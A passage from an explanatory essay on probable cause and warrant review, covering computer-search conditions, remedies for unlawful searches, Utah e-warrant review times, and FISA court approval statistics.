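The gate logs reveal little about anyone, so a 5 percent chance of success would be enough to justify copying them. The night search is so intrusive that it would need a 75 percent chance, and a 60 percent chance is not enough. Dharmapala and Miceli think cases like the gate logs are fairly common, and in those cases a probable cause rule stops searches that would do more good than harm. The rule stops fewer of these searches if probable cause means less than even odds, as many lower courts believe.

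There are real cases on both sides. In the weeks before the attacks of 11 September 2001, FBI headquarters rejected a warrant application to search the laptop of Zacarias Moussaoui, who was later convicted of conspiring with al-Qaeda. Headquarters treated probable cause as a fixed threshold, however serious the suspected crime. In *Winston v. Lee* (1985), by contrast, the Supreme Court refused to let the state cut a bullet out of a suspect, although there was probable cause and a judge had approved the operation.

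The Seventh Circuit, Posner's former court, has adopted something like a sliding scale. According to the UNC School of Government's *Probable Cause*, it has accepted that officers need more evidence to arrest someone for a minor crime than for a serious one. Few other lower courts have addressed the question.

The danger lies in *L*, because police who can describe a frightening enough crime could search almost anyone. If the suspected breach would be catastrophic, say with a loss of 1,000,000 on the scale used above, even the night search passes the test at a probability of about 1 in 6,600. *Why Crime Severity Analysis is Not Reasonable* raises a similar worry about courts, in reply to a scholar's proposal that judges give suspects in minor cases more protection than they have now. It predicts that judges would be more likely to reduce protection for suspects in serious cases.

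Posner's test also leaves open when the check should happen, since a magistrate could apply it before a search as easily as a court could afterwards. Dharmapala and Miceli say their argument for warrants would work with either standard. The case for later review also depends on the claim that the threat of damages will make police weigh the harm honestly. In Dharmapala and Miceli's model, that claim does not hold for officers who plant evidence.

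### Conditions on computer searches

Kerr made a narrower argument in *Ex Ante Regulation of Computer Search and Seizure* in 2010. He accepts that magistrates should check for probable cause and for a specific description of the place and the evidence. He objects to a newer practice, in which magistrates refuse to sign a warrant for a computer unless the police accept conditions on how they will carry out the warrant. The conditions may govern whether officers can take the computer away, how soon they must search it, which methods they may use and when they must return it.

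Kerr calls such advance judgments "highly error-prone" because the magistrate makes them after hearing only the government. He explains why in a Volokh Conspiracy blog post, *The Historical Role of Warrants, Particularity, and Magistrates*. Applications are short and contain few facts about how the search will go. Magistrates, some of whom are not lawyers, can invent new conditions for each warrant. If a condition is too strict, the police may break it while acting reasonably. The later court case is then about whether they followed the condition, so judges never decide what makes a computer search reasonable. Kerr would leave the limits to appeals courts, which can develop them from real searches.

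Ohm (2011), in *Massive Hard Drives, General Warrants, and the Power of Magistrate Judges*, replies that Kerr has misunderstood what the conditions are for. Police who have probable cause to look for a few files usually copy or remove the whole drive, which is full of material they have no grounds to see. Courts long ago let officers take filing cabinets to the station and sort them there. But Kerr had estimated in 2005 that an ordinary drive could hold as much text as one floor of a university library, and by 2011 Ohm could point to computers with twelve times that capacity. Families share computers, and an email company's servers hold the messages of millions of strangers.

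Ohm sees conditions on computer warrants as a substitute for the probable cause and specific description that nearly all of these warrants lack. Without such conditions, Ohm argues, a consistent judge might have to refuse almost every computer warrant. Federal appeals judge Alex Kozinski proposed conditions requiring technicians outside the investigation to sort the data, pass on only what the warrant covers, and return or destroy the rest. His court made rules like these binding in 2009 but reduced them to advice the following year, after the Justice Department asked it to reconsider.

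Whether conditions on a search can wait until later depends on when the harm happens. *Executing Warrants for Digital Evidence* (Kerr, 2015) proposed that police should be free to take and look through everything, but should ordinarily not be allowed to use files outside the warrant except in an emergency. A court can enforce that rule afterwards by refusing the evidence, but it cannot undo an officer's reading of a private letter. Kerr's approach suits cases where the main danger is how the government will use the information, and Ohm's is better where the reading itself is the harm.

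### Who can complain afterwards

Later review depends on victims who have a reason to complain and something to gain from it. American law gives them two main remedies. A defendant can ask the court to exclude the evidence, and any victim can sue for damages.

Exclusion helps only people whom prosecutors charge. If police search the settlement and find nothing, there will be no trial and no evidence to exclude. The Seventh Circuit's *Llaguno v. Mingey* (1985) arose from such a search. Chicago police looking for a killer searched a family's home and held one son, David, for 42 hours without charging him or taking him before a magistrate. The killer was David's brother, who lived elsewhere and whom other officers shot dead during the search. Prosecutors never charged anyone who lived in the house, so the family's remedy was to sue.

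Some defendants cannot use exclusion either, because they can object only if the police violated their own rights, as Justia's *Narrowing Application of the Exclusionary Rule* explains. In *United States v. Payner* (1980), federal agents flagrantly violated other people's rights in order to get evidence against a man who they knew could not challenge the violations. The Supreme Court held that the trial court could not exclude the evidence.

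Defendants who can object seldom succeed. In a study of about 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, published in 1983, Peter Nardulli found that defence lawyers asked the court to exclude physical evidence in about 345 cases (4.6 percent) and succeeded in about 52 (0.69 percent). In *More on Search Warrants, Good Faith, and Probable Cause*, Dripps cites another study, limited to cases with search warrants in seven places. Judges excluded evidence in at most 2 percent of cases in six of the places and in 11 percent in the seventh.

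Dripps thinks these figures show that most searches with a warrant are sound, because judges rarely excluded evidence even in places where lawyers often asked them to and courts were liberal. Steven Duke, his opponent in the exchange, attributed them to judges who were hostile to the Fourth Amendment and defence lawyers who neglected it. Either explanation would produce these figures, so they cannot show who was right. They also do not measure how many searches are unlawful, because a search that leads to no charge never reaches a court file. Observers who accompanied police officers judged about 30 percent of the officers' searches unconstitutional, as the previous section described.

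The same low figures weaken a common complaint about exclusion, which Posner (1982) raises in *Excessive Sanctions for Governmental Misconduct in Criminal Cases*, that the excluded evidence may be essential to convicting a dangerous criminal. This happens, but not often. Dripps cites an estimate that California lost 0.9 percent of its felony arrests to the exclusionary rule between 1976 and 1979.

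The second remedy, damages, is limited because American judges have given officers immunity from many suits if they could reasonably have believed they were acting lawfully. Amar complains that a victim can often recover nothing from the officer or the government. He would make the government liable, without immunity, and let it discipline its officers as it saw fit. He would add punitive damages, because most unlawful searches never reach a court. For small injuries, such as harassment on the street, he would allow group lawsuits and guarantee minimum awards. Victims who won would recover their lawyers' fees. Judges could also order a police force to stop an abusive practice, since no payment can compensate someone the police have killed.

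Amar insists that his proposals belong together, and warns conservatives not to cut back the exclusion of evidence without strengthening civil remedies. The Supreme Court has since cut back exclusion substantially. In *Hudson v. Michigan* (2006), it refused to exclude evidence after police broke the rule requiring them to announce themselves before entering a home, partly because it considered civil remedies effective. Officers still have their immunity. The strongest argument for later review therefore depends on a system that the United States does not have.

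Lammon objects that the system would still depend on judges who know what the search found. The hindsight experiments described in the previous section support that worry less than one might expect, at least for rulings on probable cause. Amar answers that a judge could keep the result of the search from the jury if it would prejudice them.

### How approval can weaken later review

Amar's old complaint about warrants, that they protect the searcher, applies to modern law too. Under the good-faith rule from *United States v. Leon* (1984), for example, courts usually admit the evidence even when a warrant turns out to be faulty. The Supreme Court reasoned that exclusion exists to deter police misconduct, and that penalizing an officer for a magistrate's mistake does not deter such misconduct. Courts can still exclude the evidence if the officers were dishonest or reckless in their affidavit,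 if the magistrate had obviously abandoned neutrality, or if the warrant was plainly defective on its face. Two years later, in *Malley v. Briggs*, the Court applied the same standard to claims for damages against officers.

Suppose the application for the settlement warrant does not show probable cause, but a magistrate signs the warrant without reading the application. The signature makes later review harder, even though the magistrate checked nothing. If the elders go on trial or sue, showing that the police lacked good grounds will no longer be enough. They must show that no reasonable officer would have relied on the warrant.

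A warrant requirement can leave people worse off than if police needed no approval. Suppose, using invented numbers, that police want to carry out 100 baseless searches. Later review gives the victims a remedy in 30 percent of the searches that go ahead without a warrant, but in only 5 percent of those that go ahead with one.

| | Stopped beforehand | Carried out | Remedied later | Neither stopped nor remedied |
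|---|---|---|---|---|
| Later review only | 0 | 100 | 30 | 70 |
| Careful approval | 60 | 40 | 2 | 38 |
| Careless approval | 5 | 95 | 5 | 90 |

Careful approval is by far the best of the three, and careless approval is the worst. With these figures, a magistrate would have to stop at least 27 of the 100 searches to make up for the lost remedies. The comparison is a little unfair to approval, because preventing a search is better than compensating for it afterwards. It also leaves out the searches that officers drop because they would have to write down their reasons or fear a lawsuit.

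The Court has extended this protection beyond magistrates' errors. In 1987 it admitted evidence that an officer had found while relying on a statute that courts later held unconstitutional. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor objected that legislators would have an incentive to pass such laws, since police could use them until a court struck them down. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that the authorities had withdrawn five months earlier. A police employee had forgotten to remove it from the database. The Court voted five to four to admit what the officers found, so even a withdrawn approval could protect a search.

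Dripps defends the shield. Police apply for warrants because they want evidence that will stand up in court, and applying takes time and effort. If a warrant did not make the evidence more likely to stand up, they would apply less often. Courts also treat other decisions as final, such as an indictment or, unless it is irrational, a jury's verdict. He would go further than *Leon* and stop later courts from reconsidering probable cause at all, but only where prosecutors or senior officers had properly screened the application first, because his argument depends on somebody having examined the evidence closely before the search.

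Amar suggests a form of advance approval that would give officials "absolutely no immunity". A judge could require approval where there is good reason to expect officials to be overzealous, which would also put their reasons on record before the search. A jury could still find the search unreasonable, though in a close case it might count the approval in the officials' favour. Officials would gain less by asking for approval, so the law would have to require them to ask. But they would have more reason to tell the judge everything they knew, because an approval based on incomplete facts would not protect them later.

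## How often do judges refuse warrants, and what does a high approval rate show?

Whether a warrant requirement protects anyone depends on how many baseless searches magistrates stop. With the previous section's invented figures, magistrates had to stop at least 27 in every 100 to make up for the remedies that a warrant takes away. Nobody has measured the real share. Researchers have instead measured how often judges refuse warrants and how long they take to decide, which are easier to observe. Judges refuse very few and usually decide within minutes.

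### From River City to Utah

For decades the main source was *The Search Warrant Process* (1985), by Van Duizend, Sutton and Carter. They collected the records of 928 warrants from seven American cities, which they gave code names because some participants insisted on anonymity. A researcher lived in "River City" for three and a half months, and the team watched officers present 84 applications to magistrates. The median review took two minutes and twelve seconds. The seven cities were not a representative sample, and magistrates may have taken more care than usual with a researcher in the room.

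De Figueiredo and colleagues had far more data. Utah introduced electronic warrants in 2008, after its supreme court excused police who had taken a blood sample without a warrant. Alcohol disappears from the blood quickly, and applying in person took too long. By 2018 at least 45 states had some form of electronic warrant.

To request a warrant, a Utah officer chooses an electronic template and fills in the facts, the place to search, the items to seize and a summary of the officer's own experience, known as the "hero statement". The system alerts the judge on duty, who usually decides without speaking to the officer. Each district generally has one judge on duty at a time, for a week to a month, who also handles bail, protective orders and other urgent requests, some of them late at night. The system records, to the second, when the judge opens an application and when the judge decides.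 As far as the researchers know, no other state records when a judge opens an application.

They obtained these records for 33,465 applications, which more than 3,200 officers sent to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. Of every 100 new applications, judges approved 90 at once and refused 6, and officers withdrew the other 4. Officers then resubmitted most of the 10 that had failed, and judges approved 7 of them, so 97 ended in a warrant. Officers submitted one application seventeen times. The researchers usually leave out the withdrawn applications, and so emphasize approval rates of 93 percent at first submission and 98 percent in the end. They concede that judges might have refused most of the withdrawn ones.

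The median review took three minutes and three seconds, and about one in ten took a minute or less. These times are upper limits on how long judges spend reviewing, because the clock keeps running while the judge corrects the wording of the warrant or answers the telephone.

Refusals took longer than approvals, with a median of 6 minutes 54 seconds compared with 2 minutes 50 seconds. In principle a refusal could be quicker, since a judge can stop reading once a necessary element is missing. De Figueiredo and colleagues infer that judges open an application expecting to approve it and finish quickly if everything looks normal.

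### Did the judges read the applications?

The researchers conclude that judges skimmed or did not fully read at least half of the applications they approved. The median approved application had 979 words, which takes about four minutes to read at 238 words a minute, the average speed for adults reading nonfiction. But judges read legal documents faster than most people, and much of an application is standard text. The part that states the facts had a median of only 465 words. A judge who went straight to it could read it at an ordinary speed in two minutes.

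De Figueiredo and colleagues tested several other harmless explanations. Requests for blood samples from suspected drunk drivers are urgent and nearly identical, but excluding them raises the median approval time by only 21 seconds, to 3 minutes 11 seconds. Excluding resubmitted applications adds three seconds, and excluding applications that closely resemble others slightly lowers the median.

They also found almost no correlation between the length of an application and the time a judge spent on it (0.069, where 1 would be a perfect match). This is weaker evidence of careless reading than it seems. The times include applications that stayed open for as long as 43 hours, and a few cases like that can hide a relationship that holds for the rest. When the researchers controlled for other factors, every extra 600 words added about a minute. Their figures for warrants that concern a single type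 of crime also suggest that judges spent longer on longer documents:

| Type of crime | Approved warrants | Median length (words) | Median review time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 6,246 | 659 | 1:58 |
| Drugs | 31 | 852 | 2:08 |
| Property | 593 | 1,149 | 3:22 |
| Violence | 702 | 1,190 | 3:17 |
| Other | 2,754 | 1,403 | 3:25 |
| Vice and morals | 968 | 1,416 | 3:49 |

Dividing length by time gives 335 to 410 words a minute in every row, a fast but possible pace for a practised reader. Medians cannot show what happened in any one case, but these are consistent with a typical judge reading most of a typical application quickly.

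The fastest approvals are harder to defend. Excluding drunk-driving cases and resubmissions, judges approved 1,863 applications within a minute each. The median time was 43 seconds, and the median length was 1,008 words, about the same as in the full set. To read only the facts in that time, a judge would have to read more than 600 words a minute, a speed at which people can scan for a particular word. One judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night search based on nearly 2,700 words of dense facts.

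### What the approved warrants contained

Speed matters only if it leads to bad decisions, so de Figueiredo and colleagues also read 231 randomly chosen approvals in detail. Most were sound, as they had expected, but several had very weak support. In one, officers who had found a stolen gun under the passenger seat of a stopped car asked for DNA swabs from both people in the car, without explaining in the application what the DNA would show. In another, an officer had good evidence that someone was sharing child pornography over a home internet connection, and the judge approved a search of everybody who lived there. More often the faults were minor, such as missing addresses or confusing language that judges had copied from the officer's draft.

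They then read 40 of the approvals that took a minute or less. In one, the officer had typed "a rose gold iPhone" in the space for the place to search. The judge approved it in 39 seconds, and the warrant named no owner and no address. Read literally, it let the police seize anyone's rose gold iPhone if it had a clear case and a broken screen protector. The mistake was probably harmless, because the officer knew whose phone it was. But the owner's protection came from the officer's good faith, which a warrant is supposed to make unnecessary.

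De Figueiredo and colleagues do not report how many warrants were defective in either sample, so their reading shows that bad approvals occur but not how often. If they had found 12 defective warrants among the 231, for example, the estimated rate among all approvals would be about 5 percent, give or take 3 points.

### Strict and lenient judges

Some judges approved nearly everything, while colleagues in the same district approved less than 80 percent. In one district the slowest judges took nine or ten times as long as the fastest. These gaps are too large for every judge to be applying the same standard with the same care. Chance explains some of the extremes, because the comparison includes judges with only 31 decisions. The state keeps no record of which judge refused an application, so the researchers inferred this from the judges' duty periods and had to leave out two of the eight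 districts.

Legal training seems to affect how often judges approve warrants. About 7 percent of the judges had no law degree, and the odds of approval were about 60 percent lower before judges who had one. If a judge without a degree approved 97 of 100 applications, a judge with one would approve about 93. Former prosecutors were also less likely to approve applications, which surprised the researchers.

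Several officers told the researchers they knew which judges to avoid and had often held back applications until a more favourable judge came on duty. If officers save their weakest cases for lenient judges, the strict judges see stronger cases and still refuse more of them, so the true gap between judges may be wider than the recorded one.

### The courts' reply

KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026) quotes an April 2026 statement from the Utah courts. The courts said they had raised problems with the research methods and data almost a year before publication, and that the researchers had not made the corrections the courts suggested. According to the courts' own data, judges spend an average of about 12 minutes on each warrant.

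That figure can be right without contradicting the study. The researchers' three minutes is a median, although KSL NewsRadio described it as an average. If nine judges take three minutes each and a tenth judge leaves the application open for 93, the median is 3 minutes and the average is 12. The researchers' own average was 22:45, or 9:03 after they removed 17 applications that had stayed open for more than 60 hours. The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) had reported the same pattern in earlier state data. Judges approved nearly 60 percent of warrants in under three minutes, but the average was about eight.

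The complaint about inaccurate data is harder to assess, because the quoted statement does not name the errors. The researchers describe one possible fault. Some judges reported that the system had logged them out mid-review, which might have restarted the clock and made the review look too short. The researchers looked for signs of this and found none, but they say their copy of the data would probably not have shown it.

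The Salt Lake Tribune (2019) reported that when the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank, pressed for changes, the courts said there was no evidence that judges were violating anyone's constitutional rights. A high approval rate cannot disprove this, and neither can review times alone, because a judge can decide quickly and still be right.

### Twenty refusals in a thousand

Take a judge who receives 1,000 applications and refuses 20, for an approval rate of 98 percent. How good the judge is depends on how many of the applications were baseless:

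| Applications and judge | Baseless, refused | Sound, refused | Baseless, approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 baseless; the judge spots them all | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 baseless; the judge spots one in ten | 20 | 0 | 180 |
| 200 baseless; the judge reads nothing and refuses one in fifty at random | 4 | 16 | 196 |

The judge in the top row is perfect and the other two are nearly useless, yet all three have the same approval rate. In general,

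*r* = *b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*,

where *r* is the share of applications the judge refuses, *b* the share that are baseless, *c* the share of baseless ones the judge refuses, and *f* the share of sound ones the judge refuses by mistake. Court statistics supply *r* and nothing else. De Figueiredo and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how many applications deserved approval. Máximo Langer, who reviewed their article for the online journal Jotwell, accepts this but still finds their concerns persuasive.

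Utah judges refused about 6 percent of new applications. Assuming they never refused a sound one, about 12 percent of applications were baseless if judges caught half of the baseless ones, and 62 percent were if they caught only a tenth. The 62 percent figure is hard to believe, given the older study in which police found something in nearly 90 percent of searches with a warrant. But that study covered other places and years, and police may not have found what the warrant described.

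### Three innocent causes of high approval

Approval rates can be high because officers drop weak cases rather than try to justify them to a judge. Officers may also want to protect their reputation with a judge who will see their later applications. A judge known to be strict could therefore have a higher approval rate than a careless one.

The effort of applying may discourage weak cases. Pearl (2023), in *On Warrants & Waiting*, argues that having to go to the courthouse kept police from asking for doubtful warrants, and that electronic systems remove this restraint. In Utah, applications rose from about 27 a day in 2017 to 42 a day in January 2020. De Figueiredo and colleagues think the convenience of electronic applications is one cause, but police also had more digital evidence to ask for and needed warrants for more of it.

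Pearl (2025), in *Electronic Warrants Undermine Our Rights*, reports that judges approve over 98 percent of electronic applications and 92 percent of traditional ones. Some of that difference may come from how applications are counted, since the approval rate in Utah alone is 93 or 98 percent depending on whether resubmissions are included. The median review was also shorter in River City, where officers appeared in person, than in Utah. Electronic systems may still encourage weak applications, but there is little sign that they made judges hurry.

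A case that never reaches a judge can still end in a search, usually with the suspect's consent or during an arrest. Officers in the seven cities told Van Duizend and colleagues that delay and inconvenience were the main reasons they avoided warrants. A strict judge may lead officers to search without a warrant in some weak cases.

Officers may also improve a case before they file it. In some Utah districts, a prosecutor commonly reads the draft and can send the officer back for more evidence, such as another witness interview. The judge then sees a sound application and rightly approves it. But a second reader can also improve the wording without adding evidence. Researchers who examined nearly 250 drug warrants from San Diego in 1998 found stock phrases where specific facts should have been.

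Finally, a judge may send an application back with questions and approve a better version later. The final statistics count this as an approval, although the judge did what a careful reviewer should. Defenders of the secret US surveillance court, which the next section covers, explain its high approval rate in the same way. Such revision may be common in Utah, where judges eventually approved 7 of every 10 applications that failed at first. The figures don't show whether the officer added evidence, reworded a sentence or found a more lenient judge. The state's public safety department told the researchers that it deletes applications after 21 days, and the courts said they keep no refused ones, so nobody can compare the two versions.

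### Testing a reviewer's care

Outsiders can review a sample of approved warrants. *What I Learned from Reviewing 279 Search Warrants*, from the UNC School of Government, draws on visits to six North Carolina court offices and reports that some warrants to search homes after a suicide or overdose rested on weak grounds that might not survive a challenge. After police in Louisville killed Breonna Taylor in 2020 while carrying out a warrant, federal investigators reviewed the city's warrants and found systematic failures to show probable cause. The judge in Taylor's case had signed five no-knock warrants within twelve minutes.

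One person's rereading is only a second opinion, because probable cause is vague. In a 1982 survey, 166 judges expressed it as a percentage, and their answers ranged from 10 to 90. A fair test would use several readers who don't know what the judge decided. It would also include refused applications, since rereading only approvals would miss sound requests that a judge turned down.

A court could also give the same application to two judges without telling either about the other. In the hypothetical BMW case described earlier, about a quarter of the judges would have issued the warrant, so the outcome depended heavily on who read the file. If each application has a right answer, at least one judge is wrong whenever two disagree, so disagreement about 10 of 100 applications means at least 10 of their 200 decisions are wrong. Agreement doesn't rule out mistakes, because both judges may have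 missed the same flaw.

Planted requests would measure a judge's accuracy directly. An auditor could slip into the queue an application to search the closed settlement in which the witness never says when she was there, or in which the evidence concerns a different building. If the auditor also plants sound requests, the results give *c* and *f*, and the formula then gives the missing number:

*b* = (*r* − *f*) / (*c* − *f*).

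Suppose a judge who refuses 2 percent of real applications catches 5 of 50 planted bad ones and approves all the planted sound ones. Then *c* is 0.1, *f* is 0, and about 20 percent of the real applications were baseless. With a test this small, the judge's true catch rate could easily be anywhere from about 4 to 21 percent, which would put the baseless share between 9 and 47 percent. Auditors would need hundreds of planted requests, spread over many judges, and a reliable way to cancel any warrant signed for one. The test also cannot detect judges who would believe a well-written lie, unless the lie leaves some trace in the file.

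A fourth possibility is to tell judges what the searches they approved found. Utah judges who spoke to de Figueiredo and colleagues described no arrangement for reviewing the results, so a judge could approve fruitless searches for years without knowing it. A judge who learned that their warrants failed twice as often as a colleague's in similar cases would have reason to read applications more carefully.

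### Proposed reforms

De Figueiredo and colleagues do not expect courts to raise the standard of probable cause. They think a higher standard would mostly affect challenges at trial, after the search has already caused harm. They also reject a minimum review time, because judges could wait for the timer to run out without reading any more.

The researchers would rather have judges audited at random. Another judge might review an hour's decisions live, or judges might go through old approvals with police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. The evidence for audits comes mainly from tax research, which finds that the threat of an audit affects how people fill in their returns. But taxpayers face penalties, while a judge who does badly in an audit might face only embarrassment. The nearest evidence on giving judges feedback about their own and their colleagues' records comes from experiments in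 which learning about other people's behaviour changed how people voted or used electricity. The researchers know of no such experiment with judges. But many of the judges they spoke to were shocked that any review took less than a minute, and the researchers suspect that nearly all judges overestimate how long they spend on reviews.

The evidence is more direct for another proposal, hiring more judges or specialists. Utah has about five trial judges per 100,000 people, half the national average. When a wave of immigration cases reached some federal appeals courts, their judges began to find fewer faults in unrelated civil rulings. A study by de Figueiredo and others found that federal judges facing a deadline decided faster and seemed to make more mistakes. A later study confirmed that they decided faster but had mixed results on mistakes. None of this research concerned warrants.

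The researchers would also require a police chief or prosecutor to approve the riskiest requests before a judge sees them. In Utah, judges spent about two minutes longer on applications that a lawyer had already seen, probably because lawyers get involved in complicated cases. Nobody has tested whether this screening improves the applications. Six states have gone further and banned entry without knocking. At least 81 civilians and 13 officers died in forced-entry raids between 2010 and 2016, so a ban could save lives even if judges reviewed applications no more carefully.

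Pearl would require the judge and the officer to talk, at least by phone or video. The judge could then ask how an informant knew something, which a form does not allow. An Indiana supporter of electronic warrants, quoted in The Indiana Lawyer's *Marion County's new electronic system speeds process for searches*, warns that an officer may win approval in such conversations with facts that never enter the written record. Recording the conversation would remove most of that risk.

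## Has the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court been a rubber stamp?

The evidence of how judges work is better for the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (FISC), which rules in secret on the surveillance of suspected spies and terrorists, than for Utah's courts. The Justice Department and the federal courts' administrators publish separate counts of the FISC's decisions, and the gap between them gives a rough idea of how much the judges change applications before they sign. Investigators have also checked approved applications against the FBI's files.

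### Why Congress created a secret court

Until the late 1970s, presidents ordered wiretaps for national security without asking a judge. In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans, including Martin Luther King, because of their politics. Congress responded with the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), which created the court to approve national security surveillance in advance. *The Evolution and Jurisprudence of The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court* (Donohue, 2021) traces the court to this effort to check the executive branch.

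The court works in secret because a spy who learned of a wiretap would stop using the phone. The Chief Justice of the United States selects its eleven members, all of them federal trial judges. According to the Congressional Research Service, they must come from seven of the country's judicial circuits, and at least three must live within 20 miles of Washington. They serve for up to seven years, during which they continue their regular court work and take turns spending a week on duty in Washington. If a judge refuses an application, the government can appeal to a three-judge court of review.

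The Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* explains that the judge must find probable cause to believe two things about each target. The first is that the target is a foreign power, which can include a terrorist group, or an agent of one. The second is that the target is using, or about to use, the "facility" that the government wants to monitor, such as a telephone number or an email account. A detective who wants to search the closed settlement needs reason to expect evidence of a crime, but the FBI can get a FISA order without showing that the wiretap will produce evidence of a crime.

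### From the FBI's draft to the duty judge

An application begins when an FBI agent fills in a request form with the facts that support probable cause. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Execution of Its Woods Procedures* (2021), field office supervisors, headquarters officials and FBI lawyers must all approve the form. A Justice Department lawyer then turns it into an application, asking the agent for more information where necessary. Once the agent has confirmed the facts, the department usually sends the court an advance copy.

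The court's rules require the government to submit a draft application at least seven days before it wants a decision. A staff attorney at the court analyzes the draft, the judge on duty reaches a preliminary view, and the staff attorney tells the government what it is. The government can then add facts, narrow its request or withdraw it. If it goes ahead, the director or deputy director of the FBI certifies that a significant purpose of the surveillance is to collect foreign intelligence and that normal investigation could not reasonably obtain it. The attorney general or a senior deputy approves the application, and the judge rules on the final version. An order against a "US person", which includes citizens and permanent residents, lasts up to 90 days, and the government must apply again to extend it. Surveillance can start without an order only in an emergency and a few other cases.

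Most targets of FISA surveillance never learn about it, and nobody speaks for them at any stage. A judge also hears only the government's side before issuing an ordinary search warrant, but the police leave a receipt, and a defendant can challenge the search at trial. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence shows that the government gave notice in six criminal proceedings in 2025 that it meant to use certain FISA information, up from two in 2024. Between 500 and 999 people were targets of electronic surveillance orders in 2025, so perhaps one in a hundred will ever have a lawyer who can object. Prior authorization is therefore nearly the only outside check on each order.

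### Two ways to count a refusal

According to Clarke's 2014 essay *Is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court Really a Rubber Stamp?*, federal agencies sent the court 33,900 requests between 1979 and 2012, and the judges denied eleven. That is an approval rate of 99.97 percent. In 2013, Lawfare reports, the court received 1,588 requests for electronic surveillance, denied none and modified 34.

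Figures like these come from the Justice Department, which counts only signed, final applications. If a judge said during the preliminary review that an application would fail, and the government dropped it, the department did not count the refusal. In 2015 Congress required the courts to publish their own figures. Since then the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts has published a yearly *Director's Report on Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts' Activities*, which counts as denied any proposal the government abandoned after the court said it would not grant it. The report also counts changes that judges made to the government's proposed orders before the final filing.

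The new method accounts for some of the apparent surge in refusals. The Washington Times (2018) reported that the court rejected a record number of applications in 2017, 26 in full and 50 in part out of 1,614, compared with 21 in all previous years. Clarke counted 11 of those 21 before 2013 and none in 2013, so the other ten must date from 2014 to 2016, when the courts' office was starting its own count. Judges may also have become stricter, but these figures cannot show by how much.

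For 2025, the Justice Department (2026) put both counts in the same letter to Congress:

| Requests for electronic surveillance or physical search, 2025 | Justice Department | Courts' office |
|---|---|---|
| What it counts | Final applications | Final applications, plus proposals the government dropped after the court objected |
| Total | 254 | 257 |
| Approved without modification | 242 of the 250 that included electronic surveillance | 157 |
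| Modified | 8 of those 250 | 82 |
| Denied in part | None reported | 15 |
| Denied in full | None reported | 3 |

In the Justice Department's column, the court changed about 3 percent of the applications for electronic surveillance, which makes it look almost passive. In the other column, the judges changed or refused 100 of 257 proposals, or 39 percent. Most of the changes must have come during the preliminary review, before there was a final application to count. The totals differ by three, which is also the number of outright denials. This suggests that the government abandoned those three proposals.

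The second column shows that the court did not approve everything as submitted. But a modification is not a refusal. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts counts an order as modified if the judge shortened its duration, changed which person or account it covered, tightened the rules for handling the information, or added a duty to report back to the court. The target of a wiretap might care a great deal about the first two changes and never notice the last. The judges allowed at least some of the surveillance in 254 of the 257 cases, or 99 percent. In 18 cases, or 7 percent, they denied at least part of what the government wanted.

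Even the courts' count leaves out some of the judges' influence. If a judge asks for more evidence of probable cause and the government supplies it, the office does not count this as a modification, since the proposed order stays the same. Also, 2025 may not have been a typical year. In 2024 the judges decided 307 proposals of the same kind. They modified or partly denied 79 of them, or 26 percent, and denied none in full.

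Renewals inflate the number of approvals. An order against a US person lasts at most 90 days, so a year of surveillance takes at least four and sometimes five applications, and each approval counts separately. These approvals are hardly independent decisions, because a renewal repeats much of the earlier application.

The court also never sees most of the government's requests for information. In 2025 the FBI made about 29,200 requests by national security letter, a written demand for telephone, bank or other records that it can issue without a judge's approval. Under Section 702, another part of the law, the court approves rules for a whole surveillance programme rather than each target. The next section examines this arrangement.

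### A technique the court refused

In January 2025 the court turned down an FBI request to use a surveillance technique that remains classified. ODNI (2025) released a redacted version of the opinion that July. The government had failed the second part of the probable cause test, because it had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using or about to use each "facility or place" it wanted to monitor. The court had appointed an outside adviser because the request raised new legal questions.

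The case suggests that the judges will enforce a limit in the statute even when the FBI wants to use a new tool. The redactions hide the technique and the facts about the targets, so it is harder to tell how much the refusal hampered the FBI. The refusal may not be among the three denials in the table above, because the FBI's request may be the one application for electronic surveillance that the courts' office listed as still pending at the end of 2024. The office separately reported that the court ruled on a 2024 application during 2025.

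This was a dispute over what the law allows, and the judge had everything needed to decide it. A judge has a much harder time checking whether the facts in an application are true and whether any relevant facts are missing.

### What the files left out

The court has long worried about accuracy. In November 2000 it complained to the government about errors in 75 FISA applications from counterterrorism investigations. The FBI responded in 2001 with the Woods Procedures, meant to make every application "scrupulously accurate". The agent must keep a "Woods File" containing a document to support each factual statement in the application. A supervisor reviews the file and signs a form confirming that each statement is supported.

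The best-known failure concerned Carter Page, a foreign policy adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, whom the FBI suspected of acting for Russia. In August 2016 investigators wanted to put Page under surveillance, but government lawyers thought they needed more evidence. On 19 September the investigators received reports on the election from Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer, and immediately resumed discussing surveillance. The court approved it on 21 October and renewed it three times.

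The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Four FISA Applications* (2019) drew on more than a million documents and over 170 interviews. It found that the FBI team had failed to tell the Justice Department about significant information, much of which contradicted or weakened the case for probable cause. For example, another US agency had told the FBI about its past relationship with Carter Page, who had been its approved contact and had told that agency about some of his dealings with Russian intelligence officers. The application omitted this but cited earlier contacts with Russians as grounds for suspicion. WABE's *Justice Department IG Finds Widespread Problems With FBI's FISA Applications* reports 17 significant errors or omissions in total.

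One failure concerned Steele's reliability. The FBI was supposed to have his handling agent approve its description of his record, but did not. The Inspector General's office later said, in a passage quoted in emptywheel's *The Two New Material Errors Are the News from the IG Report* (2021), that the description overstated his credentials.

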